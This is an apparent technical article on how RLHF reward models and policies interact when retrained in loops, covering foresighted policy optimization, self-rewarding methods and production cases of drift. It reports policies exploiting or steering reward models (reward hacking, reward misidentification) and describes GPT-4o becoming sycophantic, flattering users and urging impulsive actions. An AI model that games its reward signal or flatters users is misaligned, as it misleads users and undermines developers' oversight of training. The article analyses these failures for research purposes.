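The second term is the steering term introduced earlier, which PPO and similar algorithms leave out. It multiplies the policy's effect on the next reward model by that model's effect on the policy's score.

To calculate dφ*/dθ, Gauthier and colleagues use *influence functions*, a tool from statistics that predicts how a fitted model would change if one training example counted for slightly more. For an answer y to prompt x with loss ℓ, the influence is

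$$I(x,y) = -H^{-1}\,\nabla_\phi\,\ell(x,y;\phi^*)$$

The gradient gives the direction in which this example pulls the parameters. H is the matrix of second derivatives of L, and its inverse adjusts for how tightly the rest of the data constrains the parameters. Where the loss curves steeply, one example changes the fit only a little.

Making an answer more likely under the policy has the same effect as giving it more weight in the next training set. The steering term therefore becomes an average of influences over the policy's answers, and the two terms combine into an ordinary policy gradient with a different reward:

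$$\tilde r(x,y) = r(x,y) + \big\langle \bar g,\; I(x,y)\big\rangle, \qquad \bar g = \mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\phi\, r(x,y)\big]$$

Here ḡ is the direction in the reward model's parameter space that most quickly raises the scores of the policy's answers. An answer gets a bonus if training the reward model on it would move the parameters in that direction, and a penalty if it would move them in the opposite direction.

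Gauthier and colleagues warn of *alignment collapse*, in which the policy's own data reinforce the reward model's errors. Their appendix gives a slightly different account, in which retraining corrects an overrated answer, but by then the policy has switched to another. A developer could keep up with shifting errors by retraining more often, but would need different data to fix reinforced ones.

### Why would foresight correct errors?

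Foresight could also help a policy mislead the next reward model, as in the career example, so the argument for foresight depends on accurate labels.

With such labels and a reward model flexible enough to fit them, retraining replaces every score with the true value, so the policy scores highest by writing good answers. The reward model doesn't have to fit perfectly, because a least-squares fit with a free constant term gets the average right on its training data. After retraining, the policy's average score therefore equals its average true value.

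In a small example of what goes wrong without foresight, answers differ only in their amount of detail, y, and their true value is 10 − (y − 3)², so 3 is best. The reward model gives a score of wy, where w is its only parameter. The policy writes every answer with the same amount of detail and is penalized 0.12y² for moving away from zero. At y = 5 the true value is 6, so accurate labels set w to 1.2. With a score of 1.2y, the best policy is y = 1.2/0.24, which is 5 again. The pair of models is therefore stable at y = 5, and if both change in small steps they end up there instead of at 3.

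The reward model's score at y = 5 is exactly right, so more labels on the policy's answers would change nothing. But the slope is wrong, because the score rises by 1.2 per extra unit of detail while the true value falls by 4. A policy that took retraining into account would stop at y = 2.68, where the true value is 9.9.

Ordinary retraining can also settle at 2.68 if the policy varies its amount of detail and the reward model has a constant term, because the refitted slope then matches the true slope near the current answers. The refitted length model discussed earlier kept improving for this reason, without any foresight. The collapse therefore requires both stale scores and either a reward model too simple or answers too uniform for the labels to show which direction is better.

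Gauthier and colleagues prove a similar result for a linear reward model, which settles beyond the best point it could reach. They found the same problem in experiments with small neural networks, running standard retraining for 4,000 iterations with accurate labels. A reward model with two hidden layers of 32 units left the policy far from the best answer, while layers of 256 units largely removed the problem. Training the smaller network on every label collected so far also brought the policy close to the best answer, but storing only the last 500 labels did not reliably help. Wolf and colleagues also found that keeping old comparisons works best. Using a larger network or keeping every label is simpler than changing the policy's training objective.

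The argument for foresight is weaker when the reward model learns from comparisons, as most do. A comparison gives information only about the difference between the policy's answer and an alternative. If some answer caused retraining to raise both scores, the policy's average score would rise with no improvement in quality, and the exact formula would reward the policy for writing that answer. Subtracting the alternative's score from the policy's objective would remove this particular incentive.

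Inaccurate raters bring back the danger Armstrong and colleagues described. If people overrate confident answers, a policy that plans ahead will optimize for confidence as efficiently as for quality.

Strong convexity ensures that retraining leads to one best fit, which changes smoothly as the policy changes, so the derivative in the steering term exists. It doesn't ensure that the fit is accurate. Gauthier and colleagues found that their small network lacked this property at all 81 points they examined during training. A simplified correction that ignored curvature still pointed in nearly the same direction as the full one, with an average cosine similarity of 0.96. This is encouraging, but both corrections come from the same formula, so their agreement does not show that the formula correctly predicts the effect of retraining.

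### Foresighted policy optimization

*Foresighted policy optimization*, or FPO, adds the steering term back into training, multiplied by a weight γ. The exact term is too expensive for a large model, because H has a row and a column for every parameter. Gauthier and colleagues therefore ignore curvature, use the reward model's current parameters, and count only the effect that training on an answer would have on that answer's own score. For a squared-error loss, this leaves the simplified term given earlier, and the corrected score is

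$$r - k\,(r - U) = (1-k)\,r + k\,U, \qquad k = \gamma\,\big\|\nabla_\phi\, r\big\|^2$$

where U is again the true value. When k is between 0 and 1, this is a weighted average of the proxy score and the truth. It is no surprise that such a score resists gaming, and the simplification also drops any bonus for raising the scores of other answers. The difficulty is that developers don't know U.

The second version estimates the error from the reward model's recent history. If the last update lowered an answer's score, the method treats the answer as still overrated and lowers its score further. If the update raised the score, the method raises it further. This *lookahead* version needs no true values to pick an answer, but the reward model still needs fresh labels for training.

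Gauthier and colleagues tested both versions on a 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model for 500 rounds. In each round, the policy wrote eight answers to one prompt, each at most 32 tokens long, and the system picked one using either the plain or the corrected score. The policy then trained to imitate that answer. A simulated rater compared the same answer with one of its own, and the reward model learned from the result by updating only its last layer.

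After training, each model answered the 817 questions of TruthfulQA, a benchmark built around common misconceptions. Qwen3.5-9B, another language model, compared the answers without being shown which method had produced each one.

| Comparison | Wins | Losses | Ties | Win rate without ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FPO with true preferences against standard retraining | 440 | 256 | 121 | 63.2% |
| Lookahead FPO against standard retraining | 242 | 201 | 374 | 54.6% |
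| FPO with true preferences against lookahead FPO | 446 | 232 | 139 | 65.8% |

The version behind the 63.2% result had much more information than standard retraining. To correct the scores, it used the simulated rater's preferences on all eight answers in every round, a total of 4,000 judgements over the run, while standard retraining used 500. A fairer comparison would have given standard retraining the extra 3,500 judgements as training data, or let the rater help pick the answers without any theory of steering.

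The lookahead result is more relevant to developers, but it is modest. Nearly half the comparisons were ties, and counting each tie as half a win lowers the win rate to 52.5%. The reported p-value of 0.029 comes from a one-sided test, and a two-sided test would give about 0.06. Each method also had only one training run, so the p-value accounts for variation between questions but not between runs. The lookahead estimate itself worked well, correctly identifying whether the reward model was overconfident or underconfident in about 93% of cases when checked against the simulated rater's preferences.

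The test shows that the corrected versions did better than standard retraining on this benchmark, but it doesn't show alignment collapse in a language model. It compares the final models with one another, not with the model before training, and it doesn't track the simulated rater's score over the 500 rounds. Standard retraining may therefore have made the model worse, left it about the same or improved it by less than FPO did.

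They may also have done better because the simulated rater pulled the policy back towards the original Llama model. The rater was a frozen copy of that model and preferred answers to which it assigned a higher probability per token, so mixing its preferences into the choice of answer acts much like a KL penalty. That could preserve truthful answers whether or not the policy was distorting retraining. Some of the wins may also come from caution. In the published examples, the version with true preferences declined to give information on vaccines that permanently modify DNA, while the standard model correctly answered that no common vaccine does so.

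A more convincing experiment would use a reward model trained in full, give every method the same number of labels, and track true quality from the first round. It would also include the simple remedies from the neural-network experiments (a larger reward model and a complete history of labels), since these may leave FPO with little to correct.

### Errors that survived fifty rounds

In older experiments, accurate labels on the policy's latest behaviour did not fix the reward model at all. Tien, He and colleagues (*Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, 2022) trained simulated robots from comparisons, using correct labels from each task's true reward function. In a feeding task, the reward model picked the better of two recordings 97.6% of the time on test data, but a robot trained against it succeeded in only 60% of attempts, compared with 99%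 for one trained on the true reward.

The reward model had learned a signed distance to the patient's mouth, so it scored moving past the mouth higher than reaching it. In nearly all the training recordings, the approach was from the front, where signed and unsigned distances give the same ranking. Tien and colleagues call this *reward misidentification*, where a reward model passes its tests but a policy trained against it behaves poorly.

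They then tried collecting new comparisons during training. In each of 50 rounds, they recorded ten attempts by the latest policy, compared these with one another and with the older recordings, and added the results to the data. The policy still performed poorly, although the reward model continued to do very well on test data.

These results may differ from those of Wolf and colleagues because the two studies treated their models differently. Tien and colleagues continued training the same reward model and the same policy in every round. Wolf and colleagues trained a new reward model each time, and they too saw little recovery when the policy continued from an overoptimised version. A restart might also have helped the robots recover, but nobody tested this. The experiment by Tien and colleagues was brief and preliminary, and it used small neural networks. It shows that misidentification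 can persist despite fresh labels, but not how often this would happen in language models.

Some of the errors had a cause that restarting or relabelling might not remove. In a task where a robot had to scratch an itch, the reward model had all the measurements it needed, including positions and forces from the previous moment, but never learned to combine them to recognise a scratch. Neither more comparisons nor a larger network helped. Performance improved sharply when Tien and colleagues added an input that recorded whether the robot had just scratched.

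## What happens when the loop learns from its own labels?

New labels correct a reward model only where they disagree with its predictions. If the reward model produces the labels itself, they don't disagree, so they can't correct its errors.

Suppose a reward model gives answer A a 0.60 chance of beating answer B, while people prefer A only 45% of the time. Let d be the gap between the two scores, so that σ(d) = 0.60, and let q be the share of labels in which A wins. The slope of the average Bradley–Terry loss is

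$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial d} = \sigma(d) - q$$

and training moves d in the opposite direction.

| Source of the labels | q | Slope | Effect on the reward model's confidence in A |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.45 | +0.15 | Falls towards 0.45 |
| The reward model, drawing winners at random from its own probabilities | 0.60 | 0 | None on average |
| The reward model, always naming the higher-scoring answer | 1 | −0.40 | Rises |

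Most self-labelling methods use the last kind, called hard labels because they treat the chosen answer as certainly better. In this example, hard labels push the reward model more than twice as strongly as human labels would, and in the wrong direction. With a step size of 1, five hard labels raise its confidence in A from 60% to 85%.

Randomly drawn labels are safer but can still cause errors. If a developer refits this gap to 100 such labels every round, q will by chance end the first round a little above or below 0.60, and the next round starts from that new value. Nothing corrects this drift, so q eventually reaches 0 or 1 and stays there.

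A model's labels depend only on its parameters, the answers and chance, so they cannot add information about people that the model lacks. Self-labelling can still improve a policy, because a model may recognise good answers more reliably than it writes them. Training on the labels can then bring the model's answers closer to its judgements, but it will also transfer the mistakes in those judgements.

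### Grading and ranking its own answers

The 2024 self-rewarding experiment by Yuan and colleagues, in which Llama 2 graded its own answers, relied on this gap between grading and writing.

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards*, removed the grading prompt. Their method, DICE, ranks a policy's answers by the score that DPO training already implies for each one, β log(π/π_ref). It starts with a policy that has been through DPO once. The policy writes 16 answers to each prompt, and the answers with the highest and lowest implied scores form a pair. DPO then trains on these pairs, with the latest policy as the new reference.

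They compared this with more DPO on the original pairs and with a prompted version of self-grading. The table gives length-controlled AlpacaEval scores (%).

| Method | Zephyr 7B, start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Llama 3 8B, start | Round 1 | Round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO on the original pairs | 12.7 | 13.4 | 5.0 | 18.2 | 20.2 | 21.0 |
| Prompted self-grading | 12.7 | 15.4 | 14.1 | 18.2 | 20.3 | 21.8 |
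| DICE | 12.7 | 19.0 | 20.7 | 18.2 | 25.1 | 27.6 |

Chen and colleagues suspect that self-grading did poorly with Llama because whole-number grades cannot distinguish between answers that are all fairly good. They chose β for each method based on its AlpacaEval score, so all these results are probably slightly too high.

DICE also needed a correction for length. Without it, the implied score picked winners that were on average 1,031 characters longer than the losers. The researchers subtracted a penalty per character, set so that winners and losers had about the same average length. In one round with Zephyr, this shortened the average answer from 2,600 to 1,848 characters and raised the model's score from 15.9% to 19.0%. Doubling the penalty lowered the score to 14.9%. The correction came from the researchers' own knowledge of the length problem, not from anything the loop detected.

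Half of each training set was original pairs, included to stop the policy from reinforcing its own judgments. They barely helped in the first round (19.0% with them, 18.9% without), but an even mixture did best over two rounds. Chen and colleagues call these pairs human preference data, but the pairs came from UltraFeedback, a public dataset labelled by an AI model.

The implied score seems to work well for judging the policy's own answers. On 500 pairs, it agreed with GPT-4o 69.8% of the time, compared with 62.4% for a separate reward model trained on the same data. GPT-4o would still disagree with about three in ten of its labels.

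Under ideal optimisation, DICE has the same target as repeated training against a fixed reward model with a moving reference. The reward r learned in the first round of DPO is also the score the new policy implies, so every later round reinforces the same preferences, including their errors. Hard labels can push the policy past that target because they treat even a small difference in r as a certain win.

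Chen and colleagues saw no further improvement after three rounds, and they note the same limit in the work of Yuan and colleagues.

### When the two answers become alike

The plateau may occur partly because the chosen and rejected answers become too similar for the model to learn from the pairs. In *Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3.1 8B for four rounds of self-rewarding and had GPT-4o-mini score the answers in each pair. The score gap between the chosen and rejected answers shrank to a ninth of its original size, and the model's internal representations of the two answers became more similar.

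The DPO gradient shows why this matters. For one pair it is

$$-\beta\,\big(1-\sigma(\Delta)\big)\,\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w\mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\big]$$

where Δ is the difference between the implied scores. The first factor is never more than β. The bracket is the difference between the direction that makes the winner more likely and the one that makes the loser more likely. Wang and colleagues prove that its size is at most a constant times the distance between the two internal representations, so as the answers converge, the gradient vanishes.

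A vanishing gradient would explain why a policy stops improving but not why it would get worse, which may be due to the labels. When two answers are almost equally good, the grader's errors determine which one is labelled better, as they did for the near-identical answers that PairRM struggled to rank in the *AIPO* experiments. Common optimisers such as Adam also rescale small gradients, so the policy's updates can stay nearly full size even when the labels mostly reflect the grader's errors.

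Wang and colleagues keep the answers apart by taking them from different times:

1. The current model and the initial model each write seven answers to a prompt, and the current model grades them all.
2. The current model's best answer becomes the chosen one. The initial model's worst answer becomes the rejected one if its grade is lower than that of the current model's worst.
3. DPO on these pairs produces a temporary "future" model, which writes seven more answers.
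4. If the best of these gets a higher grade than the chosen answer, it takes its place. DPO then trains the current model on the revised pairs.

Each round takes about twice as much compute, so the researchers compared two rounds of this method with four of ordinary self-rewarding. With this method, Llama 3.1 8B won 29.4% of AlpacaEval comparisons, up from 19.7% with ordinary self-rewarding, and Qwen2.5 7B scored 34.4 on Arena-Hard, up from 21.5. The wider gap in quality between the paired answers probably makes the labels more accurate, since a trained model's best answer is usually better than an untrained model's worst. But the current model still grades every answer. If it overrates confident answers, and training has made its own answers more confident, they will look even better next to the old ones.

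*Why Self-Rewarding Works* describes CREAM, another method for stabilising self-rewarding, which regularises training so that the model's DPO rewards stay consistent across rounds. Consistency can help identify labels that depend on chance. If a developer softened labels according to how often successive models agree, and treated "A wins" as 80% certain in the opening example, the upward push would fall from 0.40 to 0.20. It would still be in the wrong direction, because successive models can agree on the same mistake.

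### What does a log-probability reward measure?

In the January 2026 theory of *Why Self-Rewarding Works*, where the reward is log π_t and the current policy is the reference, the ideal update is

$$\pi_{t+1}(y\mid x) \propto \pi_t(y\mid x)\,e^{\log \pi_t(y\mid x)/\beta} = \pi_t(y\mid x)^{\,1+1/\beta}$$

This sharpens the distribution. If three answers have probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, and β = 1, the first answer's probability rises to 66% after one round, 87% after two and 98% after three. This happens whether the first answer is correct or a popular misconception.

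The theory measures how far this process has to go with a condition number,

$$\kappa_t = \mathbb{E}_x\left[\frac{1}{\max_y \pi_t(y\mid x)}\right]$$

which is the average inverse probability of the model's most likely answer. In the three-answer example it falls from 2 to 1.02. A single round fails on a prompt if the resulting model gives its own favourite answer a probability of one half or less. In the worst case, and ignoring logarithmic factors, the share of prompts on which any such method fails is at least on the order of

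$$\sqrt{\frac{\kappa_0 \log|\Pi|}{n}}$$

where n is the number of samples and |Π| the number of policies that training could produce. Repeated rounds do better. The remaining error falls roughly as 1/√n, while the influence of a poor starting model shrinks exponentially with the number of rounds. Each round lowers κ, which makes the next round easier.

These guarantees assume that the model class contains the ideal policy for each update, that the most likely answer always has at least some minimum probability, and that its probability exceeds that of the next most likely answer by a fixed margin. The second assumption is harder to meet for long answers. If no token ever has a probability above 0.9, the most likely 100-token answer has a probability of at most 0.003%, and κ is at least 37,000. The theory seems better suited to short answers than to open-ended chat.

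A model succeeds when it becomes confident in its own most likely answer, whether or not people prefer that answer. This can be useful in mathematics, where the most common answer is often correct, and the paper cites experiments in which log-probability rewards beat trained reward models at reasoning. But *Unleashing Implicit Rewards* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) cites a later study in which rewards based on a model's own confidence mostly sharpened its starting distribution. Performance often rose and then fell when confidence did not match correctness.

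### Updating the reward model and the policy together

A separate reward model can be updated without new human labels. In *Mutual-Taught for Co-adapting Policy and Reward Models*, Shi, Huang and colleagues (2025) retrained one by assuming that each policy is better than the last. After a round of DPO, the old and new policies answered the same prompts, and the reward model learned to prefer the new policy's answers.

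The experiment started with the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 chat model. Its length-controlled AlpacaEval score rose from 23.1% to 38.4% after one policy update and to 54.1% after a second, with the reward model retrained in between. Three rounds of DPO with the original reward model reached 47.2%, despite using more data for the policy. Retraining raised the reward model's average on RewardBench from 84.7 to 87.0. Nearly all of the gain came from reasoning questions, where it improved by 9.3 points, while its chat and safety scores changed by at most 1.2 points. The retrained reward model also worked better than the original for training a Mistral model, so it had not merely adapted to one policy.

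The assumption behind the labels holds only while training improves the policy. In the earlier length example, each new policy was worse than the last from the fourth round on, and these labels would train the reward model to score that decline as an improvement.

As precautions, Shi and colleagues kept the checkpoint that most often beat the previous policy, stopped if it won less than 60% of the time, and discarded pairs in which the new answer scored far below the old one. Both checks relied on the existing reward model, so an answer that it overrated would pass. They also used a rule for choosing shorter answers and restarted the reward model from its original version at each update, neither of which depended on the model's accuracy. Even so, they warn of over-optimisation if the rounds continue without limit.

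They also tried retraining the reward model only on its own labels for the first policy's answers. The resulting policy scored 6.3 points lower on AlpacaEval and 3.5 points lower on Arena-Hard than one trained with a mixture of these labels and the new-against-old pairs. The reward model's own benchmark score hardly changed, so the drop would have been hard to predict from that score.

In *The Flip Side of RLHF* (May 2026), Wang, Wu and colleagues went further and updated a reward model at every step of reinforcement learning, using only its own scores. Their method, SAVE, adds a second output that predicts the average score of the policy's answers to a prompt. Answers that score above this prediction count as good and those below it as bad, and training pushes the two groups' scores further apart. At first the method ignores answers that score close to the prediction, but with the published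 settings this filter gradually loosens, and from halfway through training the method includes every answer.

An example from the SAVE paper shows what the method is meant to avoid. A prompt asked for the topic of a passage, and the policy answered "Color cinematography" and "Color motion-picture photography", both correct. The reward model scored them 7.47 and 7.72. Using the highest- and lowest-scored answers as a preference pair would train the policy to widen that gap, although the answers don't differ in quality. SAVE predicted an average score of 5.38 for the prompt and counted both answers as good because they scored above it.

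The 3-billion-parameter reward model initially averaged 76.0% accuracy on six benchmarks. Except in the first two rows, the table shows its accuracy after training on answers from a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 policy.

| Reward model | Average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Original | 76.0 |
| More training on existing preference pairs | 76.4 |
| Highest answer against lowest | 76.1 |
| SAVE | 77.3 |
| SAVE with the policy frozen | 76.5 |
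| SAVE with the group's actual average in place of the prediction | 68.6 |

The hard labels gained almost nothing, as the opening example suggests. SAVE's gain is small but interesting because the benchmarks' answers come from outside the loop. The training may have helped the reward model apply what it had already learned with more consistency. On PPE Preference, which tests agreement with human preferences, the score barely moved, from 68.4% to 68.6%, and with a smaller policy it fell to 67.5%. The last row of the table shows how fragile such training can be, because SAVE trains its prediction to match that same group average.

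Policies trained with an updated reward model scored higher on AlpacaEval. Ordinary reinforcement learning with the original reward model reached 51.7%, SAVE reached 53.3% by updating the reward model during training, and a new policy trained with the improved reward model reached 54.2%. A language model judged these comparisons, and Wang, Wu and colleagues say that human studies would give stronger evidence.

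They also offer a theoretical reason for the method to work. A policy trained to get high scores exposes the reward model's mistakes, which the reward model can then learn from. The proof assumes that the self-labelled loss rises when those mistakes become more common, but that assumption is in doubt. In the opening example, the loss on self-labels falls as the reward model becomes more confident in its mistake.

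### When accurate labels are not enough

Frequent updates can ruin a reward model even when every label is correct. In April 2026, Gao, Chen and colleagues tested this on mathematics and coding problems, where a program checked the final answers. Their reward model learned to predict from a partial solution whether the finished one would be correct. When they updated it during reinforcement learning without correcting for imbalance, its accuracy quickly fell towards chance. The policy, a 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model, performed worse than one trained with a frozen reward model.

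The trouble came from imbalanced labels. This policy solved only about 8% of its training problems, so a reward model could fit most labels by always predicting failure, without learning what distinguishes a good solution. To fix this, the researchers adjusted each prediction for the difficulty of the problem and gave more weight to the rarer result. If one of eight solutions is correct, it gets a weight of 7/8 and each wrong one gets 1/8, so the correct solution counts as much as the seven wrong ones combined. Either correction alone stabilised training, and using both worked best.

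On a second model, Qwen3 0.6B, leaving out the corrections lowered the final average from 16.7% to 15.4%, still above the 11.6% before reinforcement learning. Training without the corrections therefore does not always end in collapse. The experiment is not direct evidence about self-labels, but a self-labelling loop risks the same imbalance and has no answer key to check for it.

All these methods depend on something from outside the loop, although for most of them it arrives only at the start.

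| Method | Labels in later rounds | Outside signal |
|---|---|---|
| Self-rewarding, 2024 | The model's own grades | Human-written answers and grading examples that agreed with human rankings, at the start |
| DICE | The policy's implied scores | AI-labelled pairs at the start, some of them reused every round, and a length correction |
| Temporal self-rewarding | The model's own grades | 5,000 example answers and 1,871 grading examples filtered by GPT-4o, at the start |
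| Log-probability reward | The model's own probabilities | None beyond the starting model's training |
| Mutual-Taught | The reward model's scores and "newer beats older" | The starting reward model's preference data and a length rule |
| SAVE | The reward model's own scores | The starting reward model's preference data |
| Gao, Chen and colleagues' updates | A program that checks answers | A correctness label for every new solution |

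### Repeated selection

A separate body of theory asks where such loops end up after many rounds. It studies a generative model that produces a pool of K samples, from which a *curator*, either a person or a reward model, selects one. The model trains on the selected samples and the cycle repeats. Zhao, Fu and Pham (2025), in *Convergence and Stability Analysis of Self-Consuming Generative Models with Heterogeneous Human Curation*, assume that the curator picks each sample with a probability proportional to e^r, give or take some noise. With a very large pool and the same noise for every answer, this gives

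$$p_{t+1}(y) \propto p_t(y)\,e^{r(y)}$$

which is the familiar update for a fixed reward model with β = 1 and a moving reference. In the long run, only the answers with the highest reward survive.

Even weak preferences have this effect. Suppose there are two kinds of answer, A and B, and curators who see one of each choose A 60% of the time. If p_t is the share of A and each pool contains two answers, then

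$$p_{t+1} = p_t + 0.2\,p_t(1-p_t)$$

Starting from an even split, A makes up 65% of answers after three rounds, 89% after ten and 99% after twenty. By then B has almost disappeared, even though the curators would have chosen it in 40% of direct comparisons. DPO experiments usually run for three rounds, which is too few to see this shift clearly.

Zhao and colleagues prove that without any other data the process converges, but its end point is unstable. If the preference for A falls from 50.1% to 49.9%, the final result switches from all A to all B, although this would take thousands of rounds.

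Mixing in some fixed reference data every round prevents the switch. If 10% of the training data always comes from the original even split, the share of A settles at 79% in the 60–40 example. But if the fixed portion is 60%, A settles at 53%, and the curators' preferences hardly affect the result. Zhao and colleagues prove stability when the fixed share exceeds 1 − 1/K, which is 50% for pairs and 87.5% for pools of eight. This condition is sufficient but not necessary, since 10% is enough in the example.

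The reference data may be real, but the proof also works if the starting model generated the data. Data from the starting model keeps the trained model near its starting point but adds no new information about people.

These results assume a model that fits its training distribution perfectly, has unlimited samples and is trained against a fixed reward function. Real training makes errors, and changing the probability of one answer affects others. A self-labelling grader also changes from round to round, so the convergence proofs do not cover methods such as SAVE. The proofs apply approximately when a fixed reward model selects the answers, but the answers that remain are the ones it scores highest, which may not be the best.

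### More than one curator

Involving more curators may not preserve more variety. *The Alignment Game* (Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues, 2026) analyses a loop with two curators. The model's owner first selects which outputs to train on, and the public then selects which of the new model's outputs to keep and share.

If the owner and the public share any favourite answers, only the shared ones survive. If they share none, only the owner's favourites can survive, and the public's preferences decide among those. In every case, if several answers survive, they are tied and keep their original proportions. Falahati and colleagues also prove that when the two curators disagree about the best answers, no process of this kind can at once keep both sets of favourites, give both curators equal influence and reach the same result from any starting distribution.

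The owner's advantage depends partly on the simplifying assumption that the next model exactly matches the owner's selection. If both selections had equal weight in the next model and the pools were large, the remaining answers would be those with the highest combined reward, and variety would still shrink.

Several curators can preserve variety if they have stable preferences and choose separately from large pools. Suppose there are two kinds of answer, A and B, and 55% of curators always choose an A if one is available, while 45% always choose a B. With pools of eight, a model that starts with 10% A will produce 31% after one round, 52% after two and about 55% from then on. Rare answers recover because the curators who like them can usually find one. A single reward model trained on these curators' comparisons would learn that A wins 55% of the time. If it then picked the top-scoring answer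 from every pool, starting from the same 10%, A would exceed 99% after two rounds.

The size of the pool also matters. If the same curators saw only two answers at a time, B would gradually disappear even without a reward model, because A would win 55% of the mixed pairs. The raters in the theory by Zhao and colleagues vary, but the noise is independent for each answer in the pool, so no rater consistently prefers B. The theory therefore omits the kind of disagreement that could preserve both answers.

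In practice, a language model may also learn from text that other models wrote. *When and How Human Curation Backfires* (Zhang, Wei and Zhang, 2026) studies two models that train on each other's outputs as well as their own. More human curation steadily improves a single model's alignment with its users' preferences, but with two models the benefit can shrink or even reverse.

This problem could also arise when an image captioner and an image generator train on each other's output. If people select the most vivid captions, the generator may learn from them to make more dramatic images. The captioner then trains on those images and may become worse at describing the ordinary photographs its users care about. Each selection is reasonable when people make it, but it changes the data the captioner later trains on.

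Zhang, Wei and Zhang prove that the two models settle at a single stable point if both receive enough real data every round. The proof requires smooth, strongly convex losses, which large neural networks do not have. The stable point may also be a bad one, since their analysis of when curation backfires applies to that point. A developer who tested curation on one model alone could therefore see a benefit that disappears once the models exchange data.

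## Has drift appeared in production and frontier models?

Drift has appeared in products that millions of people use. But in the published cases, no company left a fixed reward model to label round after round with no human input, so these cases test the theory only in part. In two of them, drift occurred while users or annotators were supplying fresh feedback.

### Goblins in ChatGPT

In November 2025, users complained that ChatGPT had become oddly overfamiliar, and OpenAI began checking it for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen "goblin" and "gremlin" in a few responses asked colleagues to include those words in the check. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that use of "goblin" had risen by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1, and "gremlin" by 52%. These increases did not look alarming at the time, but a bigger rise followed a few months later with GPT-5.4.

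This time OpenAI found that the mentions were concentrated in "Nerdy", one of the personalities users could choose for ChatGPT. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of goblin mentions, which made mentions per response about 78 times as common with that personality as without it. The Nerdy instructions called for playful language, which explains part of the difference. To look for other causes, OpenAI used its coding agent, Codex, to compare training answers that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers to the same tasks that contained neither. A reward signal meant to encourage the Nerdy style scored the answers with those words higher in 76.2% of the datasets.

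The 76.2% is the share of datasets, not the share of answers that mentioned goblins or how often a goblin answer beat a goblin-free one. It also doesn't show how much higher the scores were. OpenAI doesn't give the number of datasets, which could be as few as 21 (16 out of 21 is 76.2%).

The comparison also does not show why the answers that mentioned creatures scored well. The reward signal may have favoured the creature words themselves, or wittier answers that happened to contain them. Rescoring the same answers with mentions of goblins removed would help to distinguish these explanations, but OpenAI reports no such test.

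Selection spreads the habit in either case. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, describe how reinforcement learning can amplify traits that the reward does not target, using the Price equation from evolutionary biology. The covariance formula given earlier for true value works the same way for a trait that an answer either has or lacks:

$$\frac{dp}{ds} = \mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_s}(z, r) = p\,(1-p)\,(\bar r_1 - \bar r_0)$$

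Here z is 1 for answers with the trait and 0 for the rest, p is the share of answers that have it, r̄₁ and r̄₀ are the average scores with and without it, and s = 1/β as before. Even a small gap in average scores can make a trait much more common. If creature answers score 0.1 higher on average and β is 0.1, full optimisation takes them from 1% of answers to 2.7%, about the rise OpenAI first measured. If two more generations each start from the previous one's distribution with the same gap, the share reaches 17%. This is only an illustration, because OpenAI has published neither the gap nor the penalty. However, Soubki and colleagues found that estimates from the Price equation closely tracked the changes in traits when they trained language models with GRPO.

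OpenAI applied the Nerdy reward only when the Nerdy instructions were present. As creature words became more common with those instructions, they also became more common without the instructions, by nearly the same proportion. The model uses the same parameters in both settings, so training in one can easily affect the other.

The habit also had a route into later models. OpenAI reuses some model-written answers as examples for supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate them. A search of GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data turned up many goblins and gremlins, and further investigation added raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons to the list of tics. (Most of the frogs turned out to be legitimate.)

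OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, removed the reward signal and filtered creature words out of its training data. By then GPT-5.5 was already in training. It never launched with the Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 had. As a stopgap, OpenAI added an instruction to Codex never to "talk about goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons" or other creatures unless they are clearly relevant, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*. The instruction suppresses the habit without removing it, and OpenAI published a command for running Codex without the instruction.

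This case is the closest of the product cases to a closed loop. An automatic signal rewarded a tic, and a successor model learned it by imitating the first model's answers. Unlike in the loops described so far, the habit spread through imitation as well as reward. People noticed the tic because goblins are easy to spot. A tic that made answers slightly more evasive could have spread the same way with far fewer complaints.

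OpenAI has not said whether the Nerdy signal came from a trained reward model or a prompted judge, whether human labels went into it, or how often ChatGPT mentioned goblins in absolute terms. GPT-5.5 may have picked up the habit from its fine-tuning data, but the Nerdy reward may also have been active during part of its training. A training run with filtered data and the old reward would have helped to distinguish these two explanations.

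### GPT-4o and the thumbs-up button

A year earlier, OpenAI had got into trouble by using more human feedback. On 25 April 2025 it finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then a main ChatGPT model, that made it markedly *sycophantic*, or eager to please. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update combined several changes, including better use of memory, fresher data and a new reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

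Changes that are harmless separately could together produce this effect. Suppose an agreeable answer scores 1 point lower than a frank one on the primary signal but 1.5 points higher on the thumbs signal. The total reward gives the thumbs signal a weight of w and the primary signal a weight of 1 − w, so the agreeable answer gets the higher total whenever w is above 0.4. If w starts at 0.3, a single increase of 0.07 leaves the frank answer ahead, but two take w to 0.44 and put the agreeable answer ahead. Reinforcement learning would then push the model towards agreement, even though the frank answer still scores higher on the primary signal.

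OpenAI's checks missed the problem for several reasons:

- Its offline evaluations, which run a model on fixed sets of prompts, generally looked good, but none of those used to approve a launch tracked sycophancy.
- In A/B tests, which give some users the new model and compare their behaviour with that of everyone else, users seemed to like it.
- Some expert testers said that the model felt slightly off. Their concerns were mostly about tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy.

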